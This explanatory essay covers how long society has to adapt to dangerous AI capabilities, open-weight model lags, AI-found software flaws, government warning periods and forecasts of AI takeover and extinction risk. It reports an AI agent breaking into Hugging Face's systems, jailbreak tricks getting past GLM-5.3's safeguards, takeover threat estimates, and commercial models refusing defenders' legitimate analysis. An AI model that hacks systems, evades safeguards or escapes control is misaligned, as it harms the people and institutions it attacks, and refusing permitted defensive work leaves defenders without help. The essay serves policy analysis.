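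She also doubts that this approach would be enough if AI progressed very fast, with several new threats arriving within a few years. A buffer could even end without notice if someone found a way to make already public models much more dangerous. Something like this has happened on a small scale. According to KrASIA, the Chinese company Z.ai raised its model's score on ExploitBench, a test of building cyberattacks, from 24.4 to 54.4 percent between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 without changing the base model. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 and enough computing power could also have tried training it further.

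Toner's argument also leaves out the danger that an AI system escapes human control. People have long adapted to criminals using new tools, but they have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. This danger can arise before a model spreads. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that OpenAI traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model whose hacking ability it was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not released that model, so Hugging Face had no buffer in which to adapt.

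### The case for restricting access

Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They start from premises that she mostly accepts. AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, some people will certainly try, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. They conclude that governments must keep such models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. By Toner's account, their plan has three parts:

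- Governments track advanced chips, so that they know who could train or run a dangerous model.
- Companies guard the weights, the trained parameters that make up a model, against theft.
- Developers build in safeguards that stop a model from helping with attacks.

Restriction makes the most sense where extra time would not produce a defense. Mirror bacteria would be such a case if the 2024 warning is right. Extra time does help with software, because once someone fixes a flaw, attackers can't exploit it no matter what tools they have.

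Releasing a model's weights too early is also harder to correct than releasing them too late. A company that has waited too long can still publish the weights, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. This is a good argument for delay in doubtful cases, but it does not show that the delay can last forever.

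The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner supports keeping new models private for months or years, and thinks chip controls could limit how many groups train the most advanced systems. She objects to a plan that includes no measures for after restriction fails. So far, governments have not chosen indefinite restriction. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the US government debated a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and decided against it.

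### How long the buffer has lasted

Researchers usually measure the time society has to adapt by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better overall score to when the open model's weights came out. The best open model in December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model had reached its level.

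By 3 December that gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The 93 days measure how out of date the best open model had become, whereas people had 64 days to prepare for the spread of what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have had private models at these levels earlier. That would make the true buffers longer, but only the companies could have used the extra time.

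Other estimates of the overall lag are similar. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months for early 2026, and Mozilla got 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks each kind of model can complete. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, which Özcan and colleagues cite, was 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The lag therefore seems to have shrunk before 2025 and changed little since.

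An overall score averages many skills, but an attacker may need only one. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. This lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

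In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months. The estimate is based on scores reported by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, where GLM-5.3 scored 160, a closed model from March 157, and one from April 162. They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. The lag may not have grown since AISI's study, because the two groups used different tests. But AISI had warned that its result might not hold for the large jump closed models made in April, and the longer lag fits that warning.

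The date a buffer ends also depends on how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that open models with this ability had arrived, which makes the buffer about five months. But GLM-5.3 was still five points short of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index in October, and its developer, Z.ai, said it was better at finding flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Anthropic sells closed models and has some interest in calling an open rival dangerous, but its test results are still worrying because simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

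Not everyone can run a model once its weights are public. The developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it, which a government or large company can afford but most amateurs cannot. Society therefore has months to adapt before well-equipped attackers can use a new capability, and closer to the year that Epoch AI measured before someone with a home computer can.

Defenders have only somewhat better tools than attackers during the buffer before open models catch up with closed ones. A Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail closed ones by about the same amount of time. A defender using the best closed model can therefore handle tasks roughly twice as long as an attacker using the best open model can.

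### Why a lag is not the same as protection

A seven-month lag protects nobody if defenders do nothing with it, or if the most dangerous attackers get the capability some other way. Commey models both possibilities. When access to a model is restricted, a sophisticated adversary, such as a foreign intelligence service, may still steal the weights, copy the model by training on its answers, buy access through a middleman or use a rival developer's release. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer of these options.

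Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute for a restricted capability. In his illustrative baseline, the average wait is 12.6 months for sophisticated adversaries and 17 months for ordinary defenders. After a year of restriction, 61 percent of the adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would have the capability anyway. Public release at the start would also have given it to the other 39 percent of adversaries and 50 percent of defenders, and to amateurs with bad intentions, who have almost no other way to get it. On these assumptions, restriction holds back amateurs the most, followed by ordinary defenders and then sophisticated adversaries.

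A compromise is to give the model to selected defenders first and to everyone later. This helps only if the defenders finish their work before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let defenders deploy protection at a rate of *μ* a year, let adversaries find substitutes at a rate of *λ*, and let public release come after *τ* years. The probability density for defenders finishing at time *t* is *μe*^(−*μt*), and the chance that adversaries still have nothing is *e*^(−*λt*). Adding up the product of the two from 0 to *τ* gives the chance that the defenders get there first:

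*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Commey's baseline has *μ* = 2.5 (an average of 4.8 months to deploy protection) and *λ* = 0.95. The table shows the formula's results for three buffer lengths, with a faster and a slower group of defenders for comparison.

| Defenders' average time to deploy | 30-day buffer | Three months | Seven months | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
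| 2.4 months | 33% | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| 4.8 months | 18% | 42% | 63% | 72% |
| 2 years | 4% | 10% | 20% | 34% |

For the baseline defenders, working twice as fast during a three-month buffer helps slightly more than extending the buffer to seven months. Defenders who need two years gain little from any delay, because adversaries usually find another route first. Hospitals may belong in this group. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a critic of open release who argues that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change their tactics in a week.

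The last column also shows how Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could be right. If guarding weights and tracking chips raised the adversaries' average wait from about one year to ten, even the slow defenders would finish first 83 percent of the time. So the disagreement with Toner depends largely on whether anyone can block the other ways adversaries could get the capability. For example, restricting one company's model doesn't stop a foreign company from publishing a comparable one.

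Nobody has measured *μ* or *λ*. Commey lists six unknown quantities, including how long adversaries need to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm amateurs would do. He calculates which of four policies is best under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards is best in 44 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and nearly unrestricted release in 7 percent. Permanent control's share rises to 32 percent with a wider range of assumptions and falls to 8 percent with a narrower one. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not the odds that a policy is right.

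For existential risks, the most important number is the cost of an irreversible loss, which the model takes as given. Anyone who thinks public release carries a real chance of extinction would set this cost extremely high, which would make permanent control the best option in the model. But the baseline applies the cost only to open release, even though a theft could lead to the same catastrophe.

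Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders during an emergency. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker using commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Joshua Saxe argues more broadly in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that restricting Mythos kept it from defenders just as attackers were getting open models nearly as good. One incident can't show how often this happens. Commey suggests giving vetted emergency teams their own model in advance, which would not require public release.

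### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

In cybersecurity, people can count both the software flaws that AI finds and the ones that defenders fix. This makes it the best measure so far of how well society uses the time it has to adapt to new AI capabilities, even though no single flaw threatens humanity's survival.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview publicly at first. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organizations so they could search their own software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

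Repairs have been much slower, at least in the open-source software that outsiders can check. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic had listed 7,349 of its 37,966 findings. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. Of these, Anthropic had marked only 217, about 4 percent, as fixed. It had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, who had yet to fix them, and was still preparing to report the other 193.

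These counts come from the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also compares them with earlier ones. Between 8 September and 2 November, total findings grew by 11,813 and fixes by 15. The ledger listed 202 fixes in early September, which is roughly the number it had when the five-month buffer ended.

Much of the delay in fixing software flaws comes before anyone starts a repair. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that by October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws by hand, and that this checking was the bottleneck. The company now also lets maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves, which shifts work to them without reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received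 45 reports. By early November he had assessed 25 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

Publishing a security fix is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders therefore have to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them.

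The ledger probably makes the response look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software and omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic also updates it infrequently and in large batches. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic, twice the number the ledger marks as fixed, and found evidence that attackers had used only two. That is reassuring about the harm so far, but attackers had had a comparable open model for a few months at most.

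Even if there were actually five times as many repairs, they would cover only about a fifth of the valid findings on the list. Better AI shortened the search for flaws to weeks, but checking, repair and distribution still depended on a limited number of people. On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to receive reports of flaws found with AI, verify them, and send the most urgent to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures on how quickly repairs follow. A clearinghouse could speed up checking, but someone still has to write and install each repair.

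### What warning governments get

Governments can learn about a new capability before the public does. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The government also acted more forcefully that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

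This kind of withdrawal works only for models that a company keeps on its own computers. This one provided 19 days, which is useful for deciding on safeguards but far too short for most repairs. Outsiders can't tell what the government did with the time. As of early November, the government was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

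According to The Next Web, the framework does not cover open models. Officials may therefore get notice when a capability first appears in a closed model but not when an open model makes it available to everyone. Any notice of an open release depends on the developer. The company behind Kimi K3 announced the model 11 days before publishing the weights, and AISI planned to test it only after publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had first given GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its assessment of the model about a month later.

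A government that gets the full 30 days has a total warning of 30 days plus the lag. That is about three months if the lag is 64 days, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and seven or eight months for cybersecurity. Everyone else gets only the lag, unless officials or the company tell them sooner.

### What fits in the time available

The table compares the three periods with the time several measures have taken. The lags are only a rough guide for biological threats, because AISI and Epoch AI measured hacking ability, and other dangerous skills may spread at a different rate.

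| Measure | How long it has taken | 30 days | Three months | Seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a model that a company hosts | Immediate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search major software for flaws with a new model | Two months for the first 10,000 | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Set up a national clearinghouse | Just over three months after Mythos Preview | No | Almost | Yes |
| Install repairs for flaws already under attack | Typically three months | In part | In part | Mostly |
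| Repair most reported open-source flaws | More than seven months | No | No | No |
| Develop and authorize a new vaccine | 11 months for COVID-19 | No | No | No |
| Write national rules for risky experiments | 23 months for recombinant DNA | No | No | No |

The three-month figure for repairs under attack comes from Moody's, the credit-rating firm, and appeared in Infosecurity Magazine. It is worrying because it is longer than the 64 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from the closed model it matched.

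Thirty days is enough to make decisions and use what already exists. Officials can ask a company to postpone a release, warn power grid operators, and hand out any stockpiled protective equipment. In three months, defenders can search their most important software for flaws and repair the worst ones. Seven months is enough to set up new institutions and do a good deal of repair work, but not to develop a new vaccine or a set of national rules, and treaties take years.

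Some of these intervals should be shorter next time. Gold Eagle now exists, so it can start accepting reports on day 1 of the next buffer instead of day 98. Before a new model appears, governments could also vet emergency teams, agree on who gets early access, and pay software maintainers. These steps would be useful whatever the model's capabilities turned out to be.

Measures that take longer than the buffer have to begin before the capability exists. If the buffer is seven months, a vaccine program that needs 11 months would have to start at least four months before the capability exists, based only on a forecast.

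## What forecasters say about when new risks will arrive and how large they are

Planning a vaccine program that has to start before a dangerous capability exists requires a forecast of when that capability will arrive. Deciding how much to spend on the program also requires a forecast of how likely a catastrophe is and how many people it would kill. Researchers have asked for such forecasts from AI experts, employees of an AI company, the public, and superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. Most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2 percent for accuracy in one year of a US intelligence agency's tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). That record covers events no more than about two years away.

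### Dates for transformative AI

In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Toby Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median year is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from about 2029 to 2126, with a 10 percent chance on either side. He gives such AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

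Ord also reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. He thinks 2028 is the most likely single year, but gives only a 27 percent chance that AI will reach that level by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. So even one of the best-known believers in early arrival allows a 10 percent chance that it will take more than about 25 years.

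The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later dates from a standing panel surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked how likely most panel members were to agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a product on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does better than 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their tasks and costs at most five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

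Those years leave out the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, and the date of even odds moves to the late 2050s. Ord gives a 20 percent chance by 2031, eight years earlier than the experts.

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers.

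### Why the dates differ

Forecasts differ partly because of how the questions are worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines. However, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Sarma and colleagues also note that even when the definition stays the same, a different framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

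| Forecaster | Event | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 (10%) | 2030 | After 2050 (90%) |
| Ord | AI could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress | 2029 (10%) | 2038 | 2126 (90%) |
| Panel superforecasters | A product outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | – | 2047 | – |
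| Panel experts | The same | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | – | 2047 | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | – | 2116 | – |

The panel's dates assume the event happens before 2100. Only the panel's definition requires a company to sell the system at a limited price. A company could internally use an AI system that met Kokotajlo's definition, and perhaps Ord's, long before any system on sale met the panel's. The panel's dates may therefore be too late for someone worried about AI escaping human control, even if every panelist is right.

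Differences in definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. In Anthropic's surveys, staff and the public answered the same questions and largely agreed on what AI can do now, but they expected very different things by 2030. The staff may know more, since they work with the newest models every day. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company, and employees have a financial interest in its success. The survey results can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

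### A warning of takeover within three years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the usual method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as calling the three-year risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

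In an interview a few days later, transcribed in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three on the current course. These figures are roughly consistent with his lecture, because a 50 percent chance over three years, spread evenly, is about 21 percent a year.

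This is one expert's judgment. Christiano has led AI safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He was speaking as a private citizen, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His experience makes the warning worth taking seriously but doesn't show that his numbers are accurate. He expects superintelligence far sooner than the panel expects a less demanding milestone. Some of that difference may reflect newer evidence, because the panel answered in the spring, and Christiano cites hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month that autumn.

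His forecast also depends on what people do. If governments slow AI development because of warnings like his, three years without a takeover will not show that he was wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to measure opinion about the size of existential risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance of extinction, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The table below gives the median estimates for 2100. In the first three rows, the expert figures come from experts in the relevant field.

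| Cause | Catastrophe, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

On engineered pathogens, the experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was about four times the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was a hundred times higher. So the experts thought that a pathogen able to kill a tenth of humanity might well kill nearly everyone, whereas the superforecasters thought that people would almost certainly survive it.

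Forecasters also disagree about which risks are larger. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 3 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.1 percent for nuclear war, so his estimate for pathogens was about thirty times as high. Ord counted permanent collapse as well as extinction, but that is unlikely to explain the reversed order. A funder's choice between work on nuclear weapons and work on biology could therefore depend on which estimates they trust.

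Individual forecasters differed much more than the medians suggest. Even without the lowest and highest 5 percent of answers, tournament estimates of the chance of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, according to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that the answers partly reflect a general attitude to danger.

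The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 percent of them, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who found the exercise far-fetched may have been more likely to leave.

The form of the question may matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages did. One of the institute's employees expected tournament participants to be less susceptible, because they had thought about the subject before or were used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand, which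 is more than the groups differ on any risk in the table.

### Newer estimates

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Very few epidemics would threaten humanity's survival, so these estimates don't measure how much of the biological risk is existential.

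People who work on AI safety give much higher figures in surveys. Respondents to the survey of AI safety leaders gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent. Commenters objected that the survey took place around a summit on existential security, which people who dismiss such risks have little reason to attend. The survey's question was also broader than the tournament's, because it included disempowerment without extinction, such as a takeover that left most people alive.

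For a June 2026 study at MIT, a panel of 272 experts used a much lower threshold for catastrophe than the 2022 tournament did. They counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to reach that level within five years. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the number the tournament required, and an event could meet the financial threshold without killing anyone. Headlines about the two studies could therefore use "catastrophe" for very different events.

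All these figures come from different groups answering different questions. They cannot show whether opinion has become more pessimistic since 2022.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average estimate for the arrival of advanced AI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks individual forecasters, who mostly moved to earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in the first months of 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved the project's predicted dates slightly earlier again.

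A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier or later should do so now. Years of revisions toward earlier dates are therefore a sign that the early forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress. The revisions changed direction in 2025, so it is risky to assume that the next one will move the date earlier.

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across that result and the results of three AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

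The Olympiad result alone favors the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 3.7 to 1, which is a reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. It is weak evidence about whether very capable AI would kill people, which depends on how such systems would behave and how well people could control them.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The research group METR reported on 8 May, before the survey closed, that a model had already reached 3.1 hours. Most of the biosecurity experts had likewise not expected AI to cross one important threshold until after 2030, but it did so in early 2025.

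People sometimes also overestimate new technology, as the tournament's forecasters did with green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000.

Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat extending the trend. This supports using measured trends as a starting point for forecasts about AI, but is less help with extinction, where there is no trend to extend.

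### Whether short-range skill carries over

The correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero for every risk, so the most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The results therefore do not show that people who predict next year's events well agree about extinction, which would have been useful evidence.

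Superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts on the tournament's 38 short-range questions. This removes the simplest reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates, which is their reputation for accuracy on such questions. The test is weak, however, because 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and many of them concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that barely changed.

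More questions will reach their deadlines in 2030, but these may not settle much either. The tournament participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators. If events before 2030 match what both groups expect, they won't show which group is right about what comes later.

Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group's forecast was better. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by then at 1 percent and experts put it at 6 percent, so survival would favor the superforecasters' estimate by only about 1.05 to 1.

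### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because they see neither a useful reference class for AI risk nor an adequate theory of it, which leaves only judgment. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on extinctions the way people can check a weather forecaster's record against thousands of days of weather. A government that restricts its citizens because of such an estimate is asking them to accept somebody's opinion as if it were a measurement.

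Sarma and colleagues accept much of this. They list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and advise against basing policy on a single estimate. But they argue that planners can still use forecasts to identify situations worth preparing for. Military planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether such a war is plausible, whether it would be serious, and whether existing plans would be adequate.

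The reply works well for contingency plans, which are cheap. It works less well for expensive measures, because no government can prepare fully for every plausible disaster, and choosing which to prepare for requires at least a rough idea of which are more likely. Doing nothing also depends on a probability estimate, since it makes sense only if the risk is small enough to ignore.

How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on how burdensome the proposed measure is. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI. It would lower the chance of extinction by 0.038 percentage points on the superforecasters' 2022 estimate, and by 0.3 points on the experts' estimate. If a reduction of 0.01 points is enough to justify the measure, both groups should support it despite their disagreement. If it takes a reduction of 0.1 points, the decision depends on which group is right.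 Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject the measure in either case. As with warnings in general, doubts about the forecasts count more against drastic restrictions than against modest preparation.

Forecasts would be more useful if they also showed how policies would change the risk. An official who knows only that the chance of disaster is 20 percent cannot tell whether a particular law would reduce it. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different policies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* partly does this by asking many of its questions under specified scenarios for AI progress. Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which observations would change their plans, such as AI doing more than half of AI research. Officials could then act on what they measure without having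 to agree on when a risk will arrive.

### Planning with a wide range of dates

Even an interval as wide as 2029 to 2126 helps with decisions that have a known lead time. If talks on an AI treaty began in December 2026, the treaty would arrive in September 2030 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, or in March 2035 at the pace of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the same dates as for a treaty on mirror life. Ord's distribution gives the faster treaty slightly more than an 80 percent chance of arriving before transformative AI, and the slower one a chance of between 50 and 80 percent. Kokotajlo's gives them chances of about 50 percent and about 30 percent.

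Someone who knew only the median years would reach quite different conclusions. A median of 2038 would make both treaties seem certain to be ready in time, while a median of 2030 would make the slower one seem pointless. Yet Kokotajlo's own distribution gives the slower treaty nearly a one-in-three chance of being ready in time. Models of when to work on a risk also need these probabilities, because the median alone can mislead.

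Ord illustrates the point with American presidential terms. Under Kokotajlo's distribution, AI has a 28 percent chance of reaching his threshold during the current term, 35 percent during the next, 13 percent during the one after that, and 24 percent in all later terms. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of being wrong. It would be unprotected if AI came early, and it would miss the chance to start slower projects that would help if AI came late.

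Giving a forecast as a single year also makes people seem to disagree when they do not. One person may say that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that it will more likely take 10 or 20. Ord believes both claims. The first person emphasizes a possibility that would matter a great deal, and the second describes where most of the probability lies.

When a predicted event doesn't happen in the year named, people may dismiss everyone who mentioned that year. Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many news outlets reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction when its authors meant it as an illustration. But uncertainty does not entitle officials to pick whichever date they prefer. He compares officials who do so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not.

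Scientists usually estimate that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, but they attach no probabilities to that range. Governments therefore cannot tell whether a treaty that takes effect in nine years would almost certainly be early enough or would have a one-in-five chance of coming too late. Asking the same scientists for the probability that a mirror bacterium will be created within 5, 10 and 20 years would cost very little, and would let governments compare the risk with the time they need to prepare.

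## Models of when to work on a risk

Someone who accepts Ord's wide range of dates for transformative AI still has to decide what to do this year. They could prepare for an early arrival, start a project that will produce results only in the 2030s, or save their money until the danger is easier to understand. Researchers have modeled this choice mostly for AI, but the reasoning applies to any risk whose date is uncertain.

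### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a July 2014 essay, begins with a reason to wait. The further away a threat is, the less people know about how likely it is and what would help against it, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. For example, someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer, then find that another risk was more important, that policy work would have done more good, or that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

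Four other considerations favor starting early:

- Course setting means finding out whether current efforts are going in the wrong direction. The sooner people change course, the less work they waste.
- Self-improvement includes education, political influence and better-run organizations. People who gain these early can use them for longer.
- Growth means using work or money now to have more of it later. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work in the end, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.
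- Serial depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

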